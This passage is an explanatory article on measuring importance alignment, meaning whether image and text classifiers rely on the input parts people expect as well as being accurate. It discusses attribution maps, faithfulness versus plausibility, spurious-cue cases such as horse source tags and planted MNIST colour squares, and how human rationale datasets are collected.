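# Measuring whether AI models rely on the input parts people expect, apart from accuracy

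## What is importance alignment, and how does it differ from accuracy?

Importance alignment is how closely the parts of an input that a machine-learning model relies on match the parts people expect to matter. Researchers in computer vision and language processing measure it because they cannot tell from a model's answers alone which parts of the input it relied on.

Two image classifiers, programs that assign each picture one label from a fixed list, can both correctly label a photograph "electric locomotive" while relying on different parts of it. One might respond to the shape of the engine, while the other responds to the rails and would return the same label if someone painted the engine out. Their answers to this photograph would not reveal the difference. *Shared Interest* (Boggust, Hoover and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar case from tests of ResNet50, a standard image network.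 The network labelled a locomotive correctly, but the analysis put much of the importance on the surrounding tracks.

Accuracy is the share of test inputs on which a model's output equals the correct label. Computing it requires only the outputs and the labels. Both classifiers therefore have perfect accuracy here, and if every locomotive in the test set stands on rails, they may be equally accurate on all the locomotives. The rails are a spurious cue, an input part that predicts the label in the available data but is not a reason for it.

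### A human record, a model record and a rule

An input part is any unit of the input that can be given an importance score, such as a pixel, an image region, a word or a stated fact. Comparing what a model relies on with what people expect requires a record of each and a rule that turns the two records into a number. The human importance map records which input parts people mark as important, either as a yes/no mask or as graded scores. For text, the marked words or passages are called a rationale. The attribution map (or saliency map) gives each input part a score that estimates how much it influenced the model's output. An attribution method is a procedure that produces such maps.

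Suppose the locomotive photograph consists of 100 squares, and people mark the 30 that the engine covers. An attribution method picks out the 25 most influential squares for each classifier. For the classifier that uses the engine, 24 of the 25 lie on it; for the one that uses the rails, 3 do. One rule that Boggust and colleagues apply is intersection over union, the number of squares in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

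$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|G \cap S|}{|G \cup S|}$$

where $G$ is the human set and $S$ the model's. The first classifier gets 24/31, or about 0.77, and the second 3/52, or about 0.06. Their accuracy on the picture is identical.

The same approach works for text. Prasad, Nie and colleagues coined the term "importance alignment" in *To what extent do human explanations of model behavior align* (2020), which studies natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one passage entails another, contradicts it or does neither. They derived the human importance scores from explanations that annotators had written in their own words. In the simplest version, an input word counted as important if it also appeared in the explanation. They computed the model's scores with integrated gradients, which adds up how strongly the output responds to each word as the input moves from an empty baseline to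 the real text. They then measured alignment as the correlation between the two sets of scores. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a thesis on large vision models, uses a rank correlation and divides it by the average agreement among people, so a value of 1 means the model matches people as well as they match one another.

The input parts people "expect" a model to rely on can be those they think justify the label or those they think a model will actually use, and the two can differ. For Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, a human importance score is roughly an answer to why an input has the label it has. Prasad's annotators had the additional task of trying to fool a model, and when they succeeded, they also explained why they thought it had gone wrong. The score therefore depends on which kind of expectation the annotators supplied.

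On a single input, neither importance alignment nor accuracy determines the other. Boggust and colleagues show an image of a truck clearing snow, correctly labeled "snowplow", where the regions important to the network closely matched the human-drawn box but the network predicted "pickup". They also describe a model that fails on both alignment and accuracy, wrongly predicting "arctic fox" because of snow in the background.

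*Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) fitted several pretrained image networks to predict people's ratings of how authentic pictures look, then produced attribution maps for each network. Among networks that predicted the ratings about equally well, the maps agreed only weakly across architectures. The VGG networks predicted the ratings mainly by tracking image quality. These results show that a network's attribution map can't be inferred from its performance. They do not prove that the networks used different cues, because some of the disagreement may come from the attribution methods.

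### Faithfulness and plausibility

An attribution map is an estimate and can be wrong. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two properties that earlier work often treated as one. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning behind the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people.

An explanation can be convincing without reflecting the model's computation, and it can reflect the computation without being convincing. One example is a text generator that learns from human-written explanations and then writes one for each of a model's decisions. It learns to write what people would write, but nothing ties its text to the model's computation. If a judge reads such an explanation for a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and takes it for the model's actual grounds, the explanation does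 harm because it is convincing.

An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with it, since a sensible-looking highlight goes with a correct answer, even though the highlights have no connection with how the model decided. People also cannot check faithfulness by eye, because if they already understood the model, they would not need the explanation. Scoring explanations against human-provided labels pushes the evaluation towards plausibility, whatever the evaluator intended.

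The overlap between an attribution map and a human importance map, by itself, measures only how plausible the attribution map is. To conclude that the model used the input parts people marked, we also need the attribution map to be faithful, meaning that it matches what the model used. Ying and colleagues say that faithfulness is necessary before a match between human and model explanations counts as evidence that humans and the model reason similarly. Their experiments on models that answer questions about images provide some support for this. Predictions were more accurate where explanations were both plausible and faithful, but not where they were only plausible.

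Without the premise, good and bad scores can each be read in two ways. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, points out that a person looking at an odd map cannot tell whether the model or the attribution method is at fault. If the map for the locomotive highlights the rails, the classifier may have used the rails, or the method may have misplaced the importance. If it highlights the engine, the classifier may be sound, or it may have used the rails and the map fails to show it. The last case is worrying because it strengthens trust in a flawed model.

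A medical example shows the size of the gap. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026) studied networks that estimate from heart ultrasound how much blood the ventricle pumps out with each beat. The attribution maps of two architectures overlapped the ventricle at rates 18% apart, but the share of the prediction that the ventricle accounted for differed threefold. The overlap score was still informative, since it ranked the two models correctly and a map that highlighted the edge of the scan would have scored no better than chance. However, it badly understated the difference between the models.

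Evidence of faithfulness therefore has to come from something other than human rationales. In one test, researchers plant a shortcut by inserting a word that gives away the label, confirm that the trained model uses it, and check whether the attribution method ranks it near the top. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that this provides a known answer about what the model relies on, which a human rationale cannot. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no explanation will ever be strictly faithful, since any explanation simplifies what it explains, and they propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. An importance-alignment score is then informative about a model to the degree that the attribution map behind it is faithful.

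### Comparing models and comparing attribution methods

Researchers use the same alignment score to compare either models or attribution methods. To compare models, they keep the attribution method fixed and ask which model relies more on the parts that people marked. To compare attribution methods, they keep the model fixed and rank the methods by how well their maps match the human ones.

Ranking methods this way is still common. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a new attribution method. One of its several tests takes three pretrained networks as given and compares how well the maps of competing methods match object regions annotated by people. Dembinsky and colleagues condensed the evaluation measures in 362 publications into 41 groups. The measures in the largest group, with 119 references, score explanations against datasets with a known answer, some annotated by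 people and some synthetic.

For the classifier that uses the rails, an attribution method that highlights the engine ranks above one that correctly highlights the rails. Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022) point out in *EXSUM* that a model may use spurious correlations, which a faithful method ought to highlight. They accept a match with human expectations as a sign that an explanation is easy to understand, but deny that it shows the explanation is correct. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) also holds that a map should reflect the model's predictions, not the user's expectations.

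When a study compares models rather than explanation methods, an importance map that highlights the background is a finding about the model, not a fault in the method. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, makes the same distinction. It excludes work that uses explanations to investigate a model, for instance to learn whether the model is right for the right reasons, because such work does not evaluate the explanation. Only a comparison between models produces a figure that should be reported alongside accuracy.

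In *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*, Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023) showed that two models that perform almost equally well can have very different alignment scores under the same attribution method. They took a network that detects lung conditions in chest X-rays and trained it further in two ways, once to move its attribution maps into the regions that radiologists had outlined and once to move them out. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, the two versions had AUCs of 0.84 and 0.83 (AUC is the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one). Both were evaluated with Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse map from a network's later layers. The hit rate, the share of images in which the map's peak falls inside the radiologists' outline, was 0.58 for one version and 0.03 for the other.

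Baniecki and colleagues conclude that such a test mainly evaluates the model, or more exactly the model and the attribution method as a pair. The second wording is safer because their training acted directly on the attribution maps, which may have changed more than the networks' actual reliance on parts of the input.

### Other meanings of alignment, and other names

Importance alignment is whether a model relies on the parts of the input that people expect. Prasad and colleagues introduced their term by contrasting it with value alignment, the usual meaning of "alignment" in discussions of AI safety, which is the much broader matter of whether a system pursues what people want. A network that picks out protesters for a secret police may have high importance alignment without value alignment, because it may look at exactly the faces that a person would look at.

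Another line of work checks whether pictures that people judge to be alike also have similar internal representations in a network. *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (2023) uses measures of this kind. These measures do not show which parts of the input the network relies on. A network could represent locomotives as similar to trams and different from dogs, as people do, but rely on the rails in the pictures rather than the vehicles.

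Importance alignment also differs from error consistency, which *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) defines as the extent to which two systems are right or wrong on the same items beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance. Two systems that are each 90% accurate, with independent errors, would both be right on 81% of items and both be wrong on 1%, so only overlap above 82% counts. *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (2024) warns that error measures may become unreliable when systems are nearly perfect, since few errors remain to compare. Importance alignment does not have that limitation, because researchers can compute it on correct answers too. Alignment measures vary widely. *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?* (2024) examined up to 241 models on 50 measures of likeness to humans or other primates, drawn from sources that include brain recordings,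 error patterns and similarity judgements.

The literature has no settled name for comparing the input parts a model relies on with those people expect. *Saliency-Bench* (2023), a collection of image datasets with human annotations, calls this "alignment" and contrasts it with faithfulness.

| Name | Where it occurs | What it refers to there |
|---|---|---|
| Importance alignment | Prasad and colleagues | Correlation between a model's word scores and scores derived from people's explanations |
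| Human-AI alignment | Boggust and colleagues | Overlap between the model's set of input parts and the human set |
| Human feature alignment | *Sparks of Explainability* | Rank correlation of maps, relative to agreement among people |
| Human alignment | Zhou and colleagues | Fit of an explanation with what users expect |
| Localisation | Baniecki and colleagues | Whether a map falls inside an expert's outline |
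| Plausibility | Ying and colleagues | Rank correlation between human and model importance scores |
| Coherence | Nauta and colleagues | Fit of an explanation with prior knowledge and beliefs |

The term "explanation alignment" is also used, but it is easily confused with "explanatory alignment". *Aligned explanations in neural networks* (2026) uses the second term to mean that the model itself computes the importance scores and then derives its prediction from them by a simple function. That definition doesn't involve people's expectations and is closer to faithfulness by construction.

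## Why measure it when accuracy is already known?

The main argument for measuring importance alignment is that it may distinguish the locomotive classifier that relies on the engine from the one that relies on the rails when test accuracy cannot. Two equally accurate models may also suit different uses, depending on which input parts each relies on. A third argument is that people who act on a model's advice need to anticipate when it will be wrong.

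### A source tag on horse photographs

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) documented an early case by comparing two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public set of 9,963 photographs covering 20 object classes. One was a neural network, and the other was an older type that uses Fisher vectors, which are statistical summaries of small patches of a picture. Both recognised horses with high accuracy.

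Lapuschkin and colleagues then produced attribution maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes a model's output score back through its layers and divides it among the input pixels. The network's maps highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's maps highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs carry a tag naming their source. No one had noticed the tag before, since people rarely look through a dataset that large image by image.

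Editing the pictures confirmed the finding. Cutting the tag out of horse photographs sharply lowered the Fisher vector classifier's score for "horse" but barely changed the network's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari switched the classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes Hans as a horse that seemed to understand human language but was responding to his questioners' faces. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) explains that ordinary testing misses the effect because the validation and test data often contain the same spurious correlations as the training data, so accuracy stays high until someone uses the model elsewhere. It cites a network for detecting pneumonia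 that relied on markers in the X-rays that differed between hospitals. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, so the markers predicted the diagnosis.

### Two experiments with planted cues

In *Explanation Alignment*, Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan (2024) proposed averaging an alignment score over a dataset and reporting the result as a performance measure. One of their scores, the pointing game, checks whether the highest-scored pixel of an attribution map falls inside the region people consider important. They tried it on pairs of models, knowing that one model in each pair relied on a spurious cue.

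For the first pair, they used MNIST, a set of small pictures of handwritten digits, and added a coloured square to the top left corner of every picture. In one version of the data, the colour matched the digit, so every 0 had a red square, every 1 an orange square, and so on. In the other version, the colours were random. They trained a small network on each version and tested both networks on pictures with matching colours. They made the attribution maps with vanilla gradients, which measure how much the output changes in response to a small change in each pixel.

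The network trained on random colours was 98.1% accurate, and the one trained on matching colours was 99.6%. A developer with only these figures would choose the second. But the top-scored pixel lay on the digit in 69.9% of pictures for the first network and in only 4.8% for the second. When Bang and colleagues then randomised the colours in the test pictures, the second network's accuracy fell to 46.1%, while the first's stayed at 98.1%. On these pictures, the second network's top-scored pixel lay inside the square 93.7% of the time.

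Even for the sound network, the share on the digit was well below 100%. Noise in the maps may explain some of the shortfall, and some may come from legitimate use of the background, because the empty space beside a stroke helps to tell a 3 from an 8.

The next experiment used a bias that already exists in CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities' faces. In these pictures, people with black hair are more likely to be smiling than people with blond hair. Bang and colleagues selected pictures to strengthen this link to a ratio of 100 to 1 in the training data and 10 to 1 in the test data, and trained a ResNet50 to detect smiles. They trained a second ResNet50 on data in which smiles were equally common for both hair colours. They used Grad-CAM to produce the maps and treated the mouth as the region people expect to matter.

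The biased network was again slightly more accurate on the biased test data, at 93.6% against the other network's 91.8%. Its top-scored pixel was never on the mouth, while the other network's was in 26.3% of pictures. The biased network's accuracy dropped to 66.2% on balanced test data. It was right only 15% and 47% of the time for the two combinations of hair colour and expression that were rare in training.

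A score of 0% on the mouth indicates that the network relied on something else, but not what that was. Bang and colleagues had to look at the maps to find that hair or eyebrows were often highlighted. They also concede that the mouth is a narrow choice. The unbiased network's maps included cheeks and eyes, which people also use to recognise a smile.

### Equally accurate models for different uses

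Equally accurate models can differ for reasons other than spurious cues. Bang and colleagues trained three copies of the smile network on the balanced data and compared the networks' maps with outlines of several parts of the face. The table gives the share of pictures in which the top-scored pixel lay in each part.

| Network | Accuracy | Mouth | Nose | Hair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 93% | 84.0% | 2.0% | 0.1% |
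| B | 92% | 0.2% | 54.3% | 0.2% |
| C | 93% | 39.0% | 29.8% | 0.2% |

None of the three networks relied on hair. Network A relied mainly on the mouth, B on the area around the nose, and C on both. Bang and colleagues suggest avoiding a network that depends on the mouth if many people are likely to be wearing face masks. They also suggest combining networks that rely on different parts of the face, so that covering one part does not disable them all. This advice assumes that the maps are right, but Grad-CAM's maps are coarse and may not separate the nose from the mouth. Testing the three networks on masked faces would show whether B works better.

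The table also makes the previous experiment harder to interpret, because the evidence of bias there was a mouth score of 0%. Network B learned from balanced data and still scored only 0.2% for the mouth. If the mouth had been the only expected region, Network B would have looked as suspicious as the network that relied on hair. The two experiments outlined the mouth differently, so their scores are not strictly comparable, but a low score clearly depends on which parts the evaluator counted as expected.

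### Anticipating a model's errors

Many systems only give advice, and a person decides whether to follow it. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied what people need to know to make that decision well. They describe a person's idea of when an AI system is right or wrong as a mental model of its "error boundary". Someone with a poor mental model will accept bad advice and reject good advice, even from a system that is accurate overall.

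They tested this with a game in which online workers checked objects on an assembly line for defects. For each object, a worker could accept the recommendation of an AI system called Marvin or press a button to have the answer computed. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, accepting wrong advice cost 16 cents, and pressing the button earned nothing. The defects followed no pattern that workers could learn, so the only way to earn much was to learn when Marvin failed. In one game, it failed on all small circles and nothing else.

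Workers did better when one combination of two features described the failures than when it took two such combinations, and they did worse as the number of visible features grew. Irregular errors were the hardest. When Marvin was wrong on 85% of the objects that fitted the pattern and on 15% of the others, the share of workers who chose the best action stayed near 50% no matter how long they played. Bansal and colleagues conclude that systems with the same accuracy can lead to different results for the team. In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues argue that predictable performance may be worth a slight loss of accuracy.

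The connection to importance alignment is plausible, but the game did not test it. *Beyond Accuracy* mentions a "representation mismatch", in which a person thinks about different features from the ones the system uses. Objects that differ for the system can then look identical to the person, who can't see why it succeeds on one and fails on another. Someone who assumes that a locomotive classifier relies on the engine will expect errors when a signal box hides the engine, but if the classifier relies on the rails, it will fail when snow covers them.

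However, low alignment does not always make errors hard to learn. A classifier that relies entirely on a source tag has a simple error boundary, because it fails on horses without a tag and on other objects with one. After enough mistakes, a user could learn that rule as easily as the one about Marvin's small circles. The harm would come earlier, while the user still expected the classifier to recognise horses. A proper test of the argument would hold accuracy fixed and vary only which input parts the model relies on. Such comparisons are rare. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) reports little earlier research even on the broader question of how different patterns of AI errors affect teams.

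### Can the score reveal cues that nobody suspected?

Bang and colleagues claim that their measure identifies biases without prior knowledge that they exist. They reason that a developer has to specify only the region the model should use, such as the digit or the mouth. The score falls if the model relies on anything outside that region, so the developer need not think of coloured squares or hair in advance.

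Their experiments only partly test this claim, because they knew about both cues beforehand. They put the square outside the digit so that the maps could separate the two. A cue inside the expected region would leave the score high. As they point out, a classifier that recognises apples only by their redness still relies on pixels of the apple. Both experiments had an unbiased model for comparison, which a developer usually lacks. Without one, a mouth score of 26.3% might well look like a fault.

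Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, found that inspecting explanations may not help people detect a spurious cue they don't already know about. They trained image models to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To confirm that a model relied on its cue, they added the cue to other pictures and required the prediction to switch to the associated class more than 85% of the time. They then tested attribution maps and two other kinds of explanation: concept scores, which estimate how much a concept named by the user affects the output, and training-point rankings, which list the training examples that most influenced a prediction.

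Attribution maps could confirm that a model relied on a visible cue the analyst already suspected. For hand X-rays with a tag, the maps of models that relied on the tag had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 to an ideal map that marks only the tag. Unrelated pictures score near 0. But the maps of models that did not rely on the tag highlighted it too, scoring 0.46 to 0.61. None of the attribution methods reliably exposed the blur.

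Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Participants with no warning about spurious cues gave the flawed classifier a median of 4 when they saw only its predictions and 3 when they also saw any of the explanations. Only participants who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the classifier, with a median of 2.

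This doesn't refute the claim about alignment scores, because the participants had to notice something odd in a map. An alignment score compares every map with a fixed region, so nobody has to recognise the cue. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) found in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that maps can contain evidence that people overlook. For each of three planted cues, they trained 100 networks that relied on the cue and 100 that did not, then trained a classifier to tell from an attribution map which group the network belonged to. On maps from networks it had not seen, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But it had learned from networks with the same planted cue, so it could not have found a new one. They also criticise the similarity measures that Adebayo and colleagues used, which gave values above 0.96 even for maps of pure noise.

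An alignment score can reveal reliance on a cue only if the cue appears in the pictures being scored. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a classifier that had learned to recognise sheep by an artificial patch. When it misclassified a picture without the patch, Grad-CAM could not show why, because there was no patch to highlight. Bang and colleagues avoided this problem because their test data contained the same cues as their training data.

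A more serious difficulty is that attribution maps may highlight whatever stands out in a picture. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) re-examined the horse tag case in a controlled experiment. They added a translucent watermark to photographs of cats and dogs. In the confounded version, it appeared on 80% of dogs and 20% of cats, so it helped to predict the label. In the balanced version, it appeared on half of the dogs and half of the cats. They trained separate networks on the confounded version, the balanced version and pictures without watermarks, then applied five attribution methods to every network.

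The networks trained on confounded data clearly used the watermark, as their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on balanced test pictures. Yet the maps barely differed between these networks and the others. For every kind of network, the watermarked area received about twice the average importance when the watermark was present and about the average when it was absent. Whether the training data were confounded or balanced explained at most 3% of the variation in this measure. The watermark received even more importance in the maps of networks that had never seen one in training. A simple edge-detection filter, which involves no network, produced similar results.

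If this holds generally, an alignment score could fall because of a bright logo that the model ignores, and two models could get nearly the same score although only one relies on the logo. This does not overturn the original finding about horses, because Lapuschkin and colleagues also cut out the tag and pasted it in. It also does not fit the MNIST result, where the sound network's top-scored pixel never lay in the coloured square, even though the network had seen such squares throughout its training, much as in the balanced condition of Clark and colleagues. The MNIST cue was stronger, since the colour predicted the digit perfectly. Clark and colleagues tested five methods, not including vanilla gradients, at their default settings on a single standard type of network. The evidence so far suggests that maps can separate a model that relies on a cue from one that ignores it, but that they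 can't be relied on to do so.

Averaging can also hide a model's reliance on a cue. Suppose a classifier relies on the source tag whenever there is one, and otherwise on the horse. If a fifth of the horse photographs had tags, its pointing-game score for horses would fall from 100% to 80%. Across 20 equally common classes, the overall score would fall by one percentage point. Scores for each class would help, as would a breakdown by what the maps highlight. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) proposes such a breakdown, using a table that records the average importance of each segment of each picture so that analysts can look for patterns that affect only a few pictures.

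The best evidence that attribution maps can reveal an unsuspected cue comes from a method that uses no human importance maps. Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the attribution maps for each class by similarity to see whether a model used several distinct strategies. They found that their neural network, the one with sensible maps for horses, recognised some aeroplanes by the padding they had added to make the pictures square. Around aeroplanes, this padding was mostly plain blue. They had missed this cue when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by eye. Because the padding lies outside the aeroplane, relying on it would probably also have lowered an alignment score for that class.

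Delzer and Bender used this method, called SpRAy, to label groups of pictures by whether they contained a spurious cue, and report that it worked poorly when the cue was complex or when very few pictures lacked it. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Puyol-Antón and Hammers, 2025) addresses cues that people cannot see, such as the signs of a patient's sex in a chest X-ray, but the analyst must first name an attribute before the method can look for image regions linked to it. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) also works from known attributes. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) doesn't need a named cue. It looks for features shared by inputs of different classes that received the same prediction, but it finds them as directions in the model's internal representation, which someone then has to interpret. For text,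 *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) notes that studies mostly test detection methods on cues that earlier work had reported or that the researchers had inserted themselves.

Bang and colleagues' claim therefore holds in a limited form. An alignment score can signal an unsuspected cue if the cue lies outside the expected region, occurs in enough of the test pictures and shows up in the attribution maps, but someone still has to identify the cue.

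### Would harder test sets do the same job?

The obvious way to test whether a model will fail when a cue disappears is to remove the cue and measure accuracy again. Bang and colleagues did this in both experiments, and accuracy fell to 46.1% on MNIST and 66.2% on CelebA. These figures are more informative about the harm than any alignment score, and a developer could not have calculated them from the share of top-scored pixels on the digit or the mouth.

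Such a test also avoids penalizing a model for harmless reliance. Clark and colleagues note that a cue may have the same link to the label wherever people use the model. A model may also use an uninformative part of the picture, such as a watermark covering part of a dog, to correct for that part's effect on the rest. Their networks trained on the balanced data performed about equally well whether or not the test pictures had watermarks, so trying to "correct" any use they made of the watermark could only have made them worse.

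The drawback is that someone must guess the cue before they can remove it. Bang and colleagues could randomise the colours because they had added the squares, and they could balance hair colour because they knew of the bias. Nobody would have built a test set of horse pictures without source tags before noticing the tags. Even when the cue is known, developers need labels showing which pictures contain it, and Delzer and Bender observe that these are rarely available. The most important pictures, those in which the cue doesn't match the class label, may also be too few to give a reliable figure.

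Developers can sometimes discover a problem by testing a model on data from a new source, even if they haven't thought of the cue causing it. For example, a pneumonia detector that relies on one hospital's markers will probably do badly at another hospital. But this works only if the cue changes between the two sources, and a drop in accuracy may have other causes, such as different patients or equipment.

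For an alignment score, the developer instead guesses which parts ought to matter, which is usually a shorter list than everything that ought not to. That list can be wrong too, as network B's reliance on the nose shows, and someone has to mark the parts on every picture. The two kinds of test work best in sequence. A low score gives developers a reason to inspect the maps, which may suggest a cue, and they can then test how much the model depends on that cue by using pictures without it. Lapuschkin and colleagues took the last two steps with the horse photographs when they saw the tag highlighted in the maps and cut it out.

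## How do researchers record which input parts people expect to matter?

An alignment score depends on the human importance map as much as on the attribution map, and researchers collect human maps by asking people quite different things. Suppose someone has just labelled a photograph "electric locomotive". A researcher could ask:

- Which parts did you use?
- Which parts ought to count as reasons for the label?
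- Which parts do you think the model used?

People can give different answers when asked which parts of an input they used, which parts justify the label, and which parts they think the model uses. A person may recognise a locomotive from the overhead wires, believe that the shape of the engine justifies the label, and guess that the classifier relies on the rails. Developers need to know which parts should count if they want to catch spurious cues, and which parts users think the model uses if they want to know whether users will anticipate its errors. The usual datasets do not record what people think the model uses. Prasad and colleagues came closest, when their annotators explained how they thought they had fooled a model.

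| Record | What people do | Which question it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Object outline | Draw around an object | None, but researchers treat the object as what ought to count |
| Rationale for a given label | Mark the words that support it | What ought to count |
| Rationale for one's own label | Choose a label and mark the evidence for it | What the person used, as far as they can tell |
| Recognition game | Uncover the parts of a picture that identify the object | What ought to count for recognising it |
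| Gaze recording | Look at a picture, sometimes with a task | Closest to what the person used, but nobody asks them |

### Outlines drawn for another purpose

The easiest approach is to reuse existing annotations. Many image datasets include boxes around the objects or segmentation masks, which trace each object's outline. But the people who drew them only marked where the object is. Researchers who reuse these annotations therefore add the assumption that every part of the object should count equally and that nothing outside it should count.

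Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning what and where to attend*, used masks this way to test a network they had trained to attend to the parts people consider important. On 2,055 pictures of animals and vehicles from COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes, the intersection over union between the network's attention maps and the masks averaged 0.26, compared with 0.03 for the same design without that training. Even the higher score looks low, probably in part because the trained network concentrated on parts such as faces and tails while the masks covered whole animals.

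This effect can be large. In the photograph of 100 squares, the engine covers 30, but people might need only the 6 around the cab and headlamps to recognise it. A classifier that relied on exactly those 6 would then score 6/30, or 0.2, against the outline of the engine, but a perfect 1 against a map of what people need. The pointing game avoids this problem because one pixel on the cab is enough for a hit.

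### Highlighted words

For text, researchers usually show annotators the correct label and ask them to mark the words or sentences that support it. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) puts seven such datasets into a common format. The tasks include judging whether a film review is positive, checking a claim against Wikipedia and working out from a medical article whether a treatment had an effect. Average text length ranges from 16 tokens (words or pieces of words) for sentence pairs to 4,761 for articles.

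Annotators often stop once they have marked enough to justify the label. Those who worked on the film reviews were not asked to find all the evidence, so someone might mark "a masterpiece" in the first paragraph but not "superb acting" in the fifth. A model that relies on the second phrase then scores lower, even though that phrase also supports the label. DeYoung and colleagues reduced this problem by paying people to mark all the evidence in some of the test texts.

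A dataset's annotation rules can also exclude relevant words. In e-SNLI, which uses the inference task described earlier, annotators had to mark words in both sentences if the two contradicted each other, but could mark words only in the second if the first neither supported nor contradicted it. Any importance a model gives to the first sentence of such a neutral pair therefore counts as an error, even though judging how the sentences are related requires reading both.

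Careless work is another source of error. For *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, Chiang and Lee (2022) hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to mark words in 100 sentences from film reviews and 100 multiple-choice questions. When they accepted anyone whose customers had approved more than 80% of their past tasks, about 17% of the annotations for the questions had no marked words, although the instructions warned that such work would be rejected. With a threshold of 95%, only about 1.7% were empty. But at every threshold, some workers marked only the first word, chose words such as "the" apparently at random, or missed obviously important words.

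Chiang and Lee then picked reliable workers by hand and varied the instructions. Asking for important "parts" instead of "words" did not lead to longer rationales. The shortest rationales, with the fewest function words, came from workers told to mark a word if removing it would lower their confidence in the label. Workers gave longer rationales when their sample answers had whole phrases marked than when only key words were marked. Some attribution methods also scored better against rationales from particular instructions, so part of a method's score may come from the wording of the task. Few users of a dataset could check this, because the documentation for several ERASER datasets has little information about how annotators were chosen or instructed.

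### Are the marked words enough to predict the label?

Even a careful rationale may omit something that a model needs. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, tested this on six datasets, four of them from ERASER. They trained RoBERTa, a language model released in 2019, on the full texts. They then deleted everything except the marked words and measured how far the probability of the model's original answer fell:

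$$\text{sufficiency} = 1 - \max\bigl(0,\; p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid x_R)\bigr)$$

Here $x$ is the full text, $x_R$ contains only the marked words, and $\hat{y}$ is the model's answer on the full text. A value of 1 means that the probability of $\hat{y}$ did not fall when the model was given only the marked words.

One item asks whether the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997. The passage names the album in one sentence, then calls it "it" in the next, which gives the date. The rationale left out the title, and sufficiency was 0.005. Someone who has read the passage knows what "it" means, so an annotator can easily leave out the title. But sufficiency also depends on the model. In another item, the annotator marked "sits" in one sentence and "laying" in the other, which is enough to show a contradiction, yet sufficiency was 0.002. Carton and colleagues attribute this to the model,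 which they say had not learned that the two words conflict.

A fall in probability doesn't always change the answer, so the researchers also measured accuracy. When RoBERTa saw only the marked words, its accuracy dropped clearly on e-SNLI but rose on a reading-comprehension dataset, where leaving out the other words removed distracting text. Because a model trained on full texts may do poorly on fragments, they then trained models on the marked words alone. This improved results on four of the six datasets, and on three of those four the model did better than one given the full text.

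They rate the rationales as poor on this test for two datasets. One contains short excerpts from film reviews, and its rationales came from a rule applied to people's ratings of individual phrases. The other contains comments by Wikipedia editors, which annotators had searched for personal attacks. The annotators marked about 35% of the words in attacks but under 5% in harmless comments, since a comment is harmless because it contains no attack. For labels like "harmless", an alignment score therefore has to be computed from a rationale with almost no marked words to compare with the model's map.

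A model that relied only on the marked words would therefore do well on some tasks and fail on others. Before treating a rationale dataset as the standard, developers can run Carton's test on it to see whether the marked words are enough for their task.

### Two recognition games

Asking people to explain how they recognise a picture is harder, because recognition is so quick. Linsley, Eberhardt and colleagues (2017), in *What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?*, introduced Clicktionary, an online game that avoids the need for explanation. Two players work together without being able to talk:

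1. The "teacher" sees a photograph, and the "student" sees a blank screen.
2. The teacher clicks on an informative part and moves the mouse as if painting. Squares of 18 by 18 pixels appear on the student's screen wherever the cursor goes.
3. The squares keep coming, and each must lie close to the last, so the teacher has to choose the starting point carefully.
4. The student types guesses until one is right or gives up on the picture, which costs the team a penalty. The fewer squares they use, the better their score.
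5. They swap roles for the next picture.

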